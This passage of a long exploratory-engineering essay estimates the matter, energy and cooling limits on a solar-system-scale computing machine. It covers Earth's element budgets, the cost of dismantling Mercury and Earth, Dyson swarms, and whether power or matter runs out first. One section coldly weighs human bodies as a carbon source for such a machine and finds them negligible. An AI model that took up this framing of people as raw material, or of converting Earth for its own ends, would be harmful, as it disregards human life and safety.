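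Wang and colleagues estimate that the core is 0.8% carbon, give or take 0.7 percentage points. A low value has some independent support from *Carbon-depleted outer core revealed by sound velocity measurements of liquid iron–carbon alloy*, which compared the speed of sound in a liquid mixture of iron and carbon with the speed of earthquake waves through the core. About 3% to 4% carbon would explain the core's density, but more than 1.2% would make the waves too fast. Other elements must therefore account for most of the gap between the core's density and that of pure iron.

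Even by the highest of these estimates, Earth is very poor in carbon compared with the material that formed it, which makes it one of the worse sources for a machine that needs carbon. *Carbon Depletion in the Early Solar System* (Binkert and Birnstiel, 2023) reports that the Sun has about eight carbon atoms for every silicon atom, while Earth's mantle and crust have one carbon atom for every 900 silicon atoms. Heat or ultraviolet light probably destroyed most of the solid carbon in the inner solar system before the planets formed. Carbon-rich meteorites kept more of their carbon than Earth did, and comets have nearly as much relative to silicon as the dust between the stars.

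### How much hardware Earth's elements allow

A machine built from exact copies of today's processors would run out of tin first among their five main elements. Tin, the main ingredient of solder, makes up 1.4% of the processors' mass, and Earth contains about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ kg of it, enough for hardware with 0.002% of Earth's mass. Copper would run out next, when the hardware reached 0.007% of Earth's mass. Earth has about 4 × 10²⁰ kg of copper, nearly three-quarters of it in the core. But the builders could bond metal parts directly instead of soldering them, and make the heat sinks from aluminium, as many manufacturers already do. Aluminium conducts heat about 60% as well as copper at 30% of the weight, and Earth has more than 200 times as much aluminium as copper.

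Earth has about 10²⁴ kg of silicon, enough for almost any design, and enough of the elements used to dope it. Ordinary doping takes roughly one atom per million silicon atoms. Earth has about 5,400 phosphorus atoms per million silicon atoms, far more than needed. Boron is scarcer, at about two per million, but gallium can replace it and is five times as common.

At one kilogram per square metre, a full Dyson swarm of collectors at Earth's distance from the Sun would take 2.8 × 10²³ kg of metal. That is three times all the aluminium in Earth but less than a third of its magnesium, so magnesium would be a better choice.

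The choice of element matters most for carbon hardware. Building Zeus, Sandberg's diamond-like computer, would take the carbon in nearly 700 Earths. Jupiter might have enough. Its atmosphere is about 1% carbon by mass, and if its interior is similar, the planet contains around 2 × 10²⁵ kg of carbon, almost twice what Zeus would require.

Most of the carbon Zeus needs is for its wiring. Its processors and memory would take only about 5 × 10²¹ kg of carbon, a third of Earth's supply by Wang and colleagues' central estimate. The optical links could be made of glass, like today's optical fibres, and glass needs only silicon and oxygen.

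A reversible machine's speed grows only with the square root of its hardware, so a shortage of carbon would slow it less than proportionally. Earth's carbon, made into diamond, would fill 0.4% of the planet's volume, a layer about 9 kilometres deep. With the same cooling, Earley's molecular machine would then run at √0.004, or about 6%, of the rate of a planet-sized ball full of components. (Uncertainty about how much carbon is in the core means the figure could be anywhere from 2% to 9%.) Its steps per second would still be about 140 times the erasures per second that an irreversible machine could make on the same planet at the Landauer limit.

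### Replacing a scarce element

Some elements are so scarce that they would severely limit the computer's size if nothing could replace them. Indium, for example, makes up about nine billionths of Earth's mass, so a computer that was 1% indium could use less than a millionth of the planet's mass, however much iron and silicon remained.

The history of chipmaking suggests that engineers can usually find a substitute, though sometimes only by changing the whole process. Roussilhe and colleagues give neon as an example. The lasers that print many chips run on a gas that is 90% to 98% neon, a by-product of making oxygen for steelworks. The newest printing machines use extreme ultraviolet light, and they replace neon with hydrogen, which is far more plentiful.

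An abundant element can also be scarce in practice if too few factories can process it, as is the case with silicon. Silicon for chips has to be at least 99.999999999% pure, and Roussilhe and colleagues count only 35 factories in the world that can grow the single crystals. About 1% of the quartz mined in 2019 went into electronics.

Designers could also adapt the machine to the local rock. Robert Freitas takes this approach in *Terraforming Mars and Venus Using Machine Self-Replicating Systems (SRS)*, which relies on a NASA study of factories that would copy themselves on the Moon. The study based its design on the elements in lunar soil and concluded that a crash programme could, within 20 years, produce a factory that needs no supplies from Earth. Freitas considers the exact composition of the ground unimportant to how such factories would perform. Nobody has built one, so this remains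 an engineering judgement, and it is more convincing for factories made mostly of common metals than for the chips that would control them.

As a last resort, a machine could turn one element into another with nuclear reactions. A typical reaction involves about a million electronvolts or more per atom. For an element as heavy as copper, that is at least 10¹² joules per kilogram, roughly 100,000 times the energy needed to break down rock. Making elements this way might make sense for dopants but not for structural material.

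### Bradbury's silicon budget

Bradbury (1999) made the best-known estimate of how much raw material a star-sized computer would take. He calculated that if silicon wafer production kept growing at its then-current rate, industry could make enough microprocessors for one of his nested-shell computers by 2250. Built with the primitive chips of the 1990s, the computer would use most of the silicon in Venus. In a mailing-list post, *Matrioshka Brain detail*, he described the paper as "a collection of notes" rather than a formal presentation.

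Growth has been much slower than assumed. Using up Venus's silicon by 2250 would take growth of about 17% a year from the 41,000 tonnes of material that went into electronics in 2019. Wafer shipments only slightly more than doubled between 2000 and 2024, and at that pace using up the silicon would take about a thousand years. One of Bradbury's correspondents had already mocked this sort of calculation in 1999. *Self-replicating factories*, another post from the same list, quotes his reply that extrapolating the use of horses in the nineteenth century would have provided enough manure for a Dyson shell.

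Processors have also become much more powerful for their weight. Venus probably has about 8 × 10²³ kg of silicon, if its composition is like Earth's. The Sun's output divided by that mass is about 500 watts per kilogram. An A100 draws 400 watts through a chip that weighs about 1.5 grams, or 270,000 watts per kilogram. Chips like that could use the Sun's entire output with 0.2% of Venus's silicon, not counting memory. Most of the silicon in each chip only supports the thin surface layer that contains the transistors.

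The solar cells would need far more. Cells 0.15 millimetres thick, covering a sphere at Earth's distance from the Sun, would contain about 10²³ kg of silicon, or 13% of the amount in Venus. Bradbury's conclusion that a star-sized computer needs a planet's worth of raw material may therefore hold in a weaker form, but the material would go mainly into collecting energy and getting rid of heat.

### What it takes to sort ordinary rock

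In theory, sorting atoms takes very little energy. If copper makes up one atom in a million of a mixture, separating it at 300 K takes at least kT × ln(10⁶) per copper atom, about the same energy as erasing 20 bits at the Landauer limit. That comes to about half a megajoule per kilogram of copper.

Breaking the rock apart takes much more, because oxygen holds most of its elements in strong chemical bonds. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Comparisons* (2016) describes the most direct method, which is to heat the rock until oxygen escapes, and puts the energy at about 30 megajoules per kilogram of oxygen. Mantle rock is 44% oxygen, so the calculation is:

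0.44 × 30 MJ = 13 MJ per kilogram of rock

What remains is a melt of mixed metals and silicon, with some unmelted aluminium oxide, so the machine would still have to separate them.

Today's industry uses more energy than this because it needs purer products. Smelting aluminium takes about 50 megajoules per kilogram, and Roussilhe and colleagues give another 13 megawatt-hours per tonne, or 47 megajoules per kilogram, for purifying it to 99.99% by electrolysis. Silicon goes through three stages. A furnace reduces quartz to silicon that is 98% to 99% pure, a chemical reactor redeposits the silicon at nine nines of purity (99.9999999%), and slowly drawing it into a crystal raises the purity to eleven nines. The second stage alone takes about 200 megajoules per kilogram.

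These amounts of energy are small for a solar-powered machine. A one-kilogram collector that produces 272 watts could break down a kilogram of rock in 14 hours, or refine a kilogram of silicon in about nine days. Breaking down Earth's whole mantle would take 5 × 10³¹ joules, which is ten million years of the sunlight that reaches Earth, or about 40 hours of the Sun's total output. The core would need less because it is already metal. Lifting the material off the planet would take additional energy.

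Scarce elements are hard to extract because they are spread so thinly. At Earth's average concentration, a kilogram of copper is spread through 14,500 kg of rock and metal. Extracting only the copper would mean processing all of that material, but a machine that also used the iron, silicon and magnesium would get the copper almost as a by-product.

### The carbon in human bodies

Carbon offers the best case for treating people as raw material. It is useful in hardware, Earth has little of it, and a human body has about 70 times the concentration of the planet as a whole. At 18% carbon, the 4 × 10¹¹ kg of human bodies contain 7 × 10¹⁰ kg. (A conversion factor that *Quantifying the relationship between genetic diversity and population size* takes from Bar-On and colleagues, 15% of living weight, gives 6 × 10¹⁰ kg.)

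| Store of carbon | Carbon in kilograms | Human bodies as a share |
|---|---|---|
| All living things | 5.5 × 10¹⁴ | 1 part in 7,600 |
| Carbon dioxide in the air | 9 × 10¹⁴ | 1 in 13,000 |
| Dissolved in the oceans | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 1 in 500,000 |
| Sedimentary rock | 7.5 × 10¹⁹ | 1 in a billion |
| Atmosphere of Venus | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 1 in 1.8 billion |
| Earth's mantle and crust | 6 × 10²⁰ | 1 in 8 billion |
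| Whole Earth | 1.6 × 10²² | 1 in 220 billion |

The lowest estimate that Binkert and Birnstiel cite for the whole Earth is 0.037% carbon by mass, which would raise the share in the last row to one part in 30 billion. The figure for Venus comes from the mass of its atmosphere, 4.8 × 10²⁰ kg. About 98% of that mass is carbon dioxide, which is 27% carbon by mass.

The biomass figure comes from a 2018 estimate by Bar-On and colleagues, which *Estimates for the Prebiotic Reaction Volume Necessary for the Origin of Life* uses to count the atoms in living things. Plants account for 450 of the 550 billion tonnes. *The Woody Planet* attributes 315 billion tonnes to the wood of trees and 2 billion to all animals, including people. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* gives a combined total of about 0.17 billion tonnes of carbon for people, livestock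 and large wild mammals, with people making up less than half.

Human bodies aren't an unusually concentrated source of carbon either. Limestone is 12% carbon, not far below a human body, and most coal is well over half carbon. People burn about 10 billion tonnes of carbon in fossil fuels each year, so every two and a half days they release as much carbon as all human bodies contain. A carbon-rich asteroid containing that much carbon would be about 1.4 kilometres across, and the asteroid belt has hundreds of thousands of objects larger than a kilometre.

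Extracting carbon from human bodies takes less energy than extracting it from limestone, because the carbon in bodies isn't bound as carbonate. Getting a kilogram of carbon from limestone takes at least 48 megajoules, while drying body tissue that contains a kilogram of carbon takes about 8. Using all human bodies would save only 2.9 × 10¹⁸ joules, which Earth receives from the Sun in 17 seconds. The carbon in coal isn't bound as carbonate either, and there is much more of it.

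Phosphorus is another element that life concentrates. Human bodies are about 1% phosphorus, more than ten times the level in the crust, and contain 4 × 10⁹ kg in total. But phosphate ore is around 13% phosphorus, and miners dig up that total roughly every seven weeks. Human bodies hold one part in three billion of the phosphorus in the continental crust and less than one part in a trillion of Earth's total. Chipmakers would also need very little, since at one phosphorus atom per million silicon atoms, the phosphorus in one person could dope several hundred tonnes of silicon.

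## What would it cost to take a planet apart, and which would come first?

To use a planet's whole mass, a machine would have to lift the material away against the planet's own gravity. A body's gravitational binding energy is the minimum energy needed to move all its matter infinitely far apart. Dividing it by the body's mass gives the average energy needed per kilogram.

### Peeling a planet layer by layer

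Suppose a machine removes a planet of uniform density one thin layer at a time, starting from the outside.

1. When the remaining ball has radius r and density ρ, its mass is m = 4πρr³/3.
2. The next layer has thickness dr and mass 4πr²ρ dr. Lifting it to infinity takes Gm/r joules per kilogram, where G is the gravitational constant, 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ m³/kg s².
3. The layer therefore takes 16π²Gρ²r⁴ dr/3 joules. Adding up all the layers from the centre to the full radius R gives 16π²Gρ²R⁵/15.
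4. The planet's total mass is M = 4πρR³/3, so the result equals 3GM²/5R.

For Earth, the formula gives:

3 × 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × (5.97 × 10²⁴)² / (5 × 6.37 × 10⁶) = 2.2 × 10³² J

Taking Earth apart would require about 2.5 × 10³² joules, allowing for the core being denser than the outer layers. *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations* (2015) gives the same order of magnitude.

Removing the first kilogram from Earth's surface takes 63 megajoules (MJ, millions of joules), and removing the last takes almost no energy. The table gives the average energy per kilogram for Earth and three smaller bodies, including Ceres, the largest object in the asteroid belt.

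| Body | Mass | Binding energy | Average per kilogram | Time with the Sun's whole output | Time with the sunlight it intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 6.0 × 10²⁴ kg | 2.5 × 10³² J | 42 MJ | 7.5 days | 45 million years |
| Mercury | 3.3 × 10²³ kg | 1.8 × 10³⁰ J | 5.4 MJ | 78 minutes | 330,000 years |
| Moon | 7.3 × 10²² kg | 1.2 × 10²⁹ J | 1.7 MJ | 5 minutes | 300,000 years |
| Ceres | 9.4 × 10²⁰ kg | 7.5 × 10²⁵ J | 0.08 MJ | 0.2 seconds | 19,000 years |

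For bodies of equal density, the energy per kilogram needed to take them apart grows with the square of the radius. An asteroid 10 kilometres across needs about 8 joules per kilogram, less than it takes to lift a kilogram one metre on Earth, while Jupiter needs more than a billion joules per kilogram.

Processing the material often takes more energy than lifting it. Breaking down mantle rock takes about 13 MJ per kilogram, a third of the energy needed to lift the rock off Earth but more than twice the average needed to lift material off Mercury. Purifying silicon for chips takes several times as much energy as lifting it from any of these bodies.

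Earth's own fuel could not dismantle it. The deuterium in the oceans holds only 7% of the energy needed to pull the planet apart against its own gravity, enough to lift about 4% of its mass. The sunlight falling on Earth would take 45 million years to supply the full amount. To finish in two years, a machine would need 1% of the Sun's output. It would therefore have to build a large swarm of solar collectors first, using material from somewhere other than Earth.

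### The heat limit

The times in the table assume that all the energy goes into lifting. In practice, launch machinery would turn some of it into heat. If that share is a tenth of the lifting energy, and Earth's surface radiates at 1,000 K, the time needed to shed the heat is:

0.1 × 2.5 × 10³² J / (2.9 × 10¹⁹ W) = 8.6 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 27,000 years

This assumes the radiating surface stays as large as Earth's is now. If it shrank along with the planet, the job would take about 45,000 years. Earth's interior also stores about 1.5 × 10³¹ joules of heat, and the machine would have to shed part of that too before it could handle the deep rock.

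Smaller bodies are much easier to cool. On the same assumptions, Mercury would take about 1,300 years, the Moon 180 years and Ceres 18 months.

The machine could finish sooner by turning some of the removed material into radiators. Doubling the radius of the sphere that encloses them would cut the time to a quarter. A cloud of radiators at 1,000 K reaching 105,000 kilometres from Earth's centre, about a quarter of the way to the Moon, would shorten the work to a century, and a cloud ten times as wide would shorten it to a year. At ten kilograms per square metre, the smaller cloud would need less than a millionth of Earth's mass.

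Getting the heat up to the radiators would be harder than building them. Finishing in a century would mean moving an average of 15 million watts of heat up through each square metre of Earth's surface. With the water coolant described earlier, pipes would take up about a third of the surface, though hotter, faster-flowing coolants would need less room.

The outgoing rock could also carry away heat if the machine used it as a coolant just before launch. On Mercury, the waste heat in this example is about 0.5 MJ per kilogram launched, enough to warm rock by roughly 550 K. Cool rock from the outer layers could absorb that much, but the deep interior is already too hot. On Earth, the waste heat is about 4 MJ per kilogram, more than solid rock could absorb.

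### Dyson's spinning planet

In 1966 Freeman Dyson proposed a way to dismantle a planet without launching anything from its surface. Freitas (1979), in *Xenology*, describes how it would work:

1. Builders lay conducting wires around the planet along its lines of latitude. A weak current through the wires creates a magnetic field.
2. Satellites carrying electrical generators produce an opposing field as they pass. The two fields push against each other, so the satellites lose orbital momentum and the planet spins faster.
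3. When Earth turns once in about 100 minutes, its equator is on the verge of lifting off. Further spinning peels material away.

Earth's rotation would then hold about 4 × 10³¹ joules, a sixth of its binding energy, and the satellites would have to supply the rest as the planet came apart. Freitas gives 4 × 10³⁰ joules, a tenth of the correct value for that rate of spin. Armagh Planetarium's *whatever happened to dyson spheres* describes the scheme for a planet like Jupiter and says it would take tens of thousands of years.

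According to Wright, Dyson argued that planets could supply enough material for a sphere several metres thick around a star. He was trying to establish what physics allows. In a 1998 interview, Web of Stories' *The Dyson sphere*, Dyson credits the idea to the novelist Olaf Stapledon and says that he was only pointing out that aliens might have built such a sphere, not advocating it.

Spinning a planet puts much of the energy directly into motion, which could reduce the heat problem. But the wires would warm up, and the planet's bulging would heat its interior. Freitas also mentions fusion rockets firing sideways along the equator, and spacecraft that would scoop gas from a giant planet and use part of it as fuel. Blowing a planet up would require at least its whole binding energy at once, and the machine would then have to collect the rubble.

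### Mercury in 31 years

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out a much faster schedule for Mercury. Their main subject was how easily a civilization could send probes to other galaxies, and they needed a Dyson swarm to power the launches. Each batch of material from Mercury becomes solar collectors, which supply the power to remove a larger batch. They made five assumptions:

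1. The collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch as useful power at Mercury, after converting it and beaming it back.
2. The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface.
3. A tenth of the available power lifts material, for example with mass drivers, which are electromagnetic launch tracks. The rest goes into breaking chemical bonds and reprocessing material, or is lost.
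4. Making the material into collectors and moving them into position takes five years.
5. Half of Mercury's material is suitable for collectors.

On these assumptions, dismantling Mercury would take 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass would leave in the last four years. The collectors would weigh 3.9 kilograms per square metre, the same as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick.

Energy hardly affects this schedule. By their figures, making a kilogram of collector takes about 180 MJ, including the energy spent on wasted material. In orbit at Mercury's distance from the Sun, that kilogram delivers around 770 watts, so it generates that much energy in about three days. The five-year processing time accounts for most of the 31 years. If processing took six months, the job would take about six years in the same model.

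Going from one square kilometre to a complete swarm takes about 55 doublings. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore argue that the details matter little as long as each generation of collectors can build a larger one. They acknowledge that cooling Mercury's core could be a problem, but suggest its heat might help power the work. They note that the surface has less iron than the core, so the first collectors might need a different design.

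They call their method exploratory engineering, working out what known physics would allow future builders to do. As Epoch AI notes, such work can identify a plausible route to a technology without establishing when anyone will build it. The 31-year figure isn't a forecast, because it relies on an assumed five-year processing time for automated factories that don't exist.

### Does the energy add up?

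The plan attracted press attention in 2012, when the writer George Dvorsky proposed dismantling Mercury. Vice's *forget wimpy plans and nimbys* quotes the astronomer Phil Plait's objection that this would take 2 × 10³⁰ joules. Popular Science's *Why Turning Mercury Into a Dyson Sphere to Harvest Solar Energy* reports that the Forbes writer Alex Knapp, with Plait's help, calculated that recovering the energy would take 174 years.

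Plait's energy figure is right, but 174 years is about a million times too long for a full swarm, which would recover the energy in about four hours even at one-third efficiency. Dismantling Jupiter would take the Sun's whole output for roughly 170 years. World of Weird Things' *why we won’t build a dyson sphere soon* (2012) adds that the calculation omitted the feedback loop, in which early collectors supply the energy to build later ones.

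Another objection, from an online discussion of Armstrong and Sandberg's paper, is that the plan violates the second law of thermodynamics. Mirrors and lenses can't make a target hotter than the source of the light, so they could focus at most about 5 × 10²¹ watts of sunlight on Mercury, far less than the plan uses near the end. One of the paper's authors replied that the collectors would first turn the light into electricity or microwaves. That answers the objection, because the collectors would shed the sunlight's entropy as waste heat in space and could then send a beam more intense than sunlight.

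### Would Mercury's surface melt?

The more serious objection is that the launch machinery would melt. The blogger thequantummilkman calculates in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* that if all the Sun's power went to Mercury and turned into heat, the surface would reach 97,000 K. The actual plan would use less power. But even if factories in orbit did all the processing and only a tenth of the lifting energy became heat on the ground, the surface would have to radiate at about 4,300 K to remove Mercury in four years. The highest melting point thequantummilkman found for any material is around 4,000 K.

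The table shows how long it would take to dismantle Mercury at various surface temperatures, assuming its radiating area stays the same. The middle column uses thequantummilkman's assumption that the machinery produces as much heat as it does lifting work.

| Surface temperature | Heat equal to the lifting energy | Heat equal to a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 13,000 years | 1,300 years |
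| 2,000 K, about where rock melts | 840 years | 84 years |
| 3,000 K, about where rock boils | 170 years | 17 years |
| 4,000 K, about the highest known melting point | 52 years | 5 years |

The blogger concludes that heat could add decades to millennia to the 31 years. That seems right for a plan that dismantles the whole planet by working from its surface, since machinery that has to stand on solid ground probably couldn't operate above 2,000 K.

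Storing the heat inside the planet wouldn't help for long. At the Sun's full power output, heat spread evenly through Mercury would warm it by more than 1 K per second. Rock also conducts heat so slowly that nearly all the heat would stay near the surface.

Some of thequantummilkman's other suggestions are more promising. Orbital rings, bands of fast-moving material that could support platforms above a planet, might hold up large radiators. Or machines on the ground could throw material a few hundred metres up for a passing satellite to catch. The collision would turn about half of the energy into heat, but most of that heat would leave with the satellite.

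The simplest answer is to use less of Mercury. Removing a small percentage of a planet's mass takes about five-thirds of that percentage of its binding energy, because the outermost layers are the hardest to lift per kilogram. Taking 1% of Mercury would therefore need about 1.7% of the energy. At 1,000 K, if a tenth of the lifting energy became heat, this would take 22 years, compared with 1,300 for the whole planet.

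Armstrong and Sandberg's plan has changed in this direction. In the same online discussion, one of them wrote that he had come to prefer very light foil collectors held up by the pressure of sunlight, which would need only the largest asteroids and leave Mercury intact. He agreed that waste heat could slow concentrated mining and thought that spreading the work across the asteroid belt would help. He considered it harder to decide how many of each kind of machine to build at each stage.

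### Comparing the sources

The table compares the main candidates. The last row is based on a collector that weighs one kilogram per square metre, stays at the same distance from the Sun as the body its material came from, and delivers a third of the light it receives. The calculation includes the energy needed to lift the material and break down the rock, but not losses or further refining.

| | Asteroid belt | Moon | Mercury | Earth |
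|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total mass | 2.4 × 10²¹ kg | 7.3 × 10²² kg | 3.3 × 10²³ kg | 6.0 × 10²⁴ kg |
| Average lifting energy per kilogram | 0.08 MJ for Ceres, less for smaller bodies | 1.7 MJ | 5.4 MJ | 42 MJ |
| Sunlight per square metre | 180 W at Ceres | 1,361 W | 9,100 W | 1,361 W |
| Closest distance to Earth's industry | 1.6 au for Ceres | 0.0024 au | 0.5 au | none |
| Time for a collector to repay its energy | 2.6 days | 9 hours | 1.7 hours | 34 hours |

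Lifting material off asteroids takes the least energy, but Mercury's strong sunlight more than makes up for its gravity. Breaking down the rock takes the same energy everywhere, so a collector near Ceres needs far longer to gather the energy used to make it than one near Mercury. These times are all short, so the order in which a machine used these bodies would probably depend more on how quickly it could build factories there and how much material it needed.

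Distance adds to the energy needed to use the asteroids. Sending a kilogram from Ceres onto a path that reaches Earth's orbit means changing its speed by about 4.9 kilometres per second, which takes 12 MJ. That is more than it takes to lift a kilogram off Mercury, and the material would still need to slow down when it arrived. Solar sails could make both changes in speed without fuel, but slowly.

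Mercury is hard to reach too, because a spacecraft falling toward the Sun gains speed that it has to lose before it can land. NASA's MESSENGER probe took more than six years to enter orbit there. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) recommends Mars because it is easier to reach, has a milder surface and offers a range of usable materials, though the paper doesn't rule Mercury out. But a collector at Mars's average distance from the Sun needs about 15 times the area of one at Mercury's for the same power. The paper gives 23 times, which is too high for the average distances. Lifting material from Mars also takes about 40% more energy per kilogram than lifting it from Mercury.

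The Moon is the nearest large source of material, and it has weak gravity and gets the same sunlight as Earth. It could supply about 30 times as much material as the whole asteroid belt. A builder who wanted space hardware soon would have good reason to start there or on small asteroids that pass near Earth, and to turn to Mercury when much more mass was needed. Earth as a whole would come last, whether ranked by heat or by the energy needed to lift its material.

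### The crust is already at hand

This order applies to material for use in space. Builders of a machine on Earth could use the crust and the existing mines, factories and power stations, without lifting the material off the planet. Raising rock by one kilometre takes about 10,000 joules per kilogram, less than a six-thousandth of the energy it needs to escape Earth's gravity.

Earth's crust has a mass of about 2.8 × 10²² kg, more than ten times that of the asteroid belt. Lifting all of it into space would take around 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, enough to dismantle Mercury, which has twelve times the crust's mass. The crust is therefore an attractive source of material for building on Earth but a poor one for a large swarm.

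A machine could still leave Earth early, because launching its first factories would take little energy compared with taking a planet apart. Lifting a million tonnes of equipment takes at least 6 × 10¹⁶ joules, which Earth receives from the Sun in less than half a second. Rockets need several times more, but the total would still be small.

If the oceans are to be kept, heat is a reason to move the machine's heavy industry into space. Earth can shed about 2.1 × 10¹⁶ W of extra heat before a runaway greenhouse begins. If all the energy used to break down rock became heat, a machine at that limit could process about 5 × 10¹⁶ kg a year. That is roughly 500 times the mass of all the materials people now extract each year, or a layer of rock 13 centimetres deep over all the land on Earth. At that rate, processing the whole crust would take about 550,000 years.

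## Which limit binds, and under what assumptions?

Whether a machine runs out of matter, power or cooling first depends mostly on its power density, the number of watts each kilogram of its hardware draws. Dividing the available power or cooling by the available mass gives a threshold in watts per kilogram. The machine runs out of power or cooling before matter if its hardware draws more than this threshold, and runs out of matter first if it draws less.

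### Brains and server racks

A human brain weighs about 1.4 kg and runs on about 20 watts, or 14 watts per kilogram. AI hardware draws several times as much per kilogram. NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 is a rack of 72 AI processors with their switches and power supplies. Lenovo, which sells a version of it, lists its power draw as 135 kilowatts, with peaks of up to 155. RDP's *GB300 NVL72* gives 120 kilowatts and a weight of 1.36 tonnes. At that weight, the rack draws 88 to 114 watts per kilogram, depending on which power figure is used.

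The rack's weight comes from a single seller, but other figures support it. NVIDIA lists a smaller server, the DGX B300, at 14.5 kilowatts and 168 kg, which is 86 watts per kilogram. Without its power supplies it weighs 123 kg, which gives 118 watts per kilogram. By Lenovo's figures, the trays that hold the rack's processors and switches weigh 675 kg in total. That leaves half of the rack's weight for the frame, power supplies, pipes and cables, which is plausible. The calculations below use 100 watts per kilogram.

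Newer racks draw more power. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* describes cooling for 227 kilowatts per rack. If the new rack weighs about as much as the GB300 rack, it could draw up to 170 watts per kilogram.

| Hardware | Watts per kilogram | Mass that a bare Earth could cool at 300 K | Mass that would use the Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 14 | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ kg | 2.7 × 10²⁵ kg |
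| AI server rack | 100 | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ kg | 3.8 × 10²⁴ kg |
| Bare A100 chip | 270,000 | 9 × 10¹¹ kg | 1.4 × 10²¹ kg |

### On Earth, cooling runs out first

A bare Earth at 300 K can shed 2.3 × 10¹⁷ W, and its mass is 6.0 × 10²⁴ kg. The threshold is therefore:

2.3 × 10¹⁷ W / 6.0 × 10²⁴ kg = 4 × 10⁻⁸ watts per kilogram

A brain draws about 360 million times as much power per kilogram as the planet could cool if all its mass were computing. Hardware with a brain's power density would therefore reach the planet's cooling limit at 1.7 × 10¹⁶ kg, or three parts in a billion of Earth's mass. Server racks would reach it at less than one part in a billion.

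The limit is lower if the oceans must remain. Earth can shed only 2.1 × 10¹⁶ W of extra heat before a runaway greenhouse begins, which is the heat given off by 2.1 × 10¹⁴ kg of server racks. That is about 160 billion racks, or 19 for each person alive. Their mass would equal roughly two years of all the materials people now extract. A machine that ran on solar cells at ground level would add less heat, but its power supply would limit it to almost the same size, because cells covering all land and sea would supply about 2 × 10¹⁶ W.

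On Earth, matter would run out first only if the hardware drew less than 4 × 10⁻⁸ watts per kilogram. Very slow reversible hardware might draw that little, but nothing built so far comes close.

### Around the Sun, the answer depends on the hardware

The Sun puts out 1.6 billion times as much power as a bare Earth can radiate at 300 K, so a swarm of machines around the Sun could power far more hardware. The table divides the Sun's output by the mass of each source of material. The last mass is Sandberg's estimate of all the matter outside the Sun that isn't hydrogen or helium, most of it in the giant planets.

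| Material used | Mass | Threshold, in watts per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid belt | 2.4 × 10²¹ kg | 160,000 |
| Moon | 7.3 × 10²² kg | 5,200 |
| Mercury | 3.3 × 10²³ kg | 1,160 |
| Earth | 6.0 × 10²⁴ kg | 64 |
| All four rocky planets | 1.2 × 10²⁵ kg | 32 |
| All heavier elements outside the Sun | 1.7 × 10²⁶ kg | 2.3 |

If the hardware drew more than 1,160 watts per kilogram, Mercury alone would supply enough mass to use all the Sun's light. If it drew less than 32 watts per kilogram, even all four rocky planets together would not supply enough.

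Server racks and brains fall on opposite sides of the lower threshold because racks use seven times as much power per kilogram. Racks totaling 64% of Earth's mass could use all the sunlight, so a swarm of them would run out of power before matter. Brain-like hardware would run out of matter first, since it would need more than twice the mass of the rocky planets to use the same power.

These thresholds assume that the machine can use all the sunlight. If it turns only a third of that light into electricity, they fall to about 390 and 11 watts per kilogram. Brain-like hardware would then run out of power before matter too, after using 77% of the rocky planets' mass.

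Sandberg sketched a swarm of this kind, called Uranos, and named matter and solar energy as its main limits. By his figures, energy is much the tighter limit. Uranos has enough processors for 10⁵¹ operations per second but only enough power to erase 7.9 × 10⁴⁵ bits per second, so at most one operation in about 130,000 could erase a bit. (He says that Uranos converts 30% of the sunlight, but the power he gives is about 8% of it. Using 30% would allow about four times as many erasures, which wouldn't change the conclusion.) More matter would help Uranos only if nearly all its operations were reversible.

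### Adding collectors and radiators

The processors are only part of a swarm. For each watt of sunlight, it would need roughly:

- 0.7 grams of collectors, at one kilogram per square metre and Earth's distance from the Sun
- 2.5 grams of radiators, if each kilogram sheds 400 watts
- 10 grams of server racks

The total is about 13 grams per watt. A swarm that used the Sun's whole output would weigh 5.1 × 10²⁴ kg, or 43% of the mass of the rocky planets. The extra material raises the rocky-planet threshold only slightly, from 32 to 36 watts per kilogram.

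Mass matters much more for a swarm built from Mercury. The planet could supply only 0.86 grams for each watt of sunlight, less than the collectors and radiators alone would need. Builders could save mass by using the same sheets to collect light and shed heat. At one kilogram per square metre, these sheets would still take 85% of Mercury, and processors made from the rest would have to draw at least 7,800 watts per kilogram to use all the power. Bare chips draw more than that, but complete server racks draw far less.

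Thicker collectors would use much more rock. Wright notes that a shell one centimetre thick at Earth's distance from the Sun would take roughly an Earth mass of material. That is half the mass of the rocky planets, and using that much would raise their threshold to 66 watts per kilogram. Server racks would still run out of power before matter, though not by much.

### What more matter or cooling is worth

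Once irreversible hardware uses all the power or cooling available, adding more hardware doesn't increase computation. Increasing whichever is short by 1% increases computation by 1%, until another limit binds.

Adding matter to a swarm increases its output until the swarm is complete, because sunlight that misses the collectors goes unused. A swarm with half the collectors, radiators and processors it needs can double its output by doubling its mass. By the estimate above, a swarm of server racks would be complete before it had used half of the rocky planets.

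Hardware close to the Landauer limit is an exception, because it could use the extra rock to spread over a larger, colder sphere. By Wright's fourth-root rule, 1% more mass allows about 0.25% more computation, and doubling the mass allows about 20% more. Today's chips are too far above the limit to gain this way.

For reversible hardware, the √(AV) law means that 1% more hardware and 1% more cooling each add about 0.5%. Heat from error correction gradually changes this balance. It affects the total rate in the same way as leakage:

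√(N(H − Nb)/a)

Here N is the number of elements, H is the heat the machine can shed per second, b is the heat per second from correcting one element's errors, and a describes friction. Let s = Nb/H be the share of the heat budget that goes to error correction. Differentiating the formula shows that 1% more hardware adds (1 − 2s)/(2 − 2s) percent to the rate, while 1% more cooling adds 1/(2 − 2s) percent.

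| Share of heat from error correction | Gain from 1% more hardware | Gain from 1% more cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| 10% | 0.44% | 0.56% |
| 25% | 0.33% | 0.67% |
| 40% | 0.17% | 0.83% |
| 50% | 0 | 1% |

The two gains always add up to 1%. At a share of 50%, the area limit has returned and more hardware is worthless.

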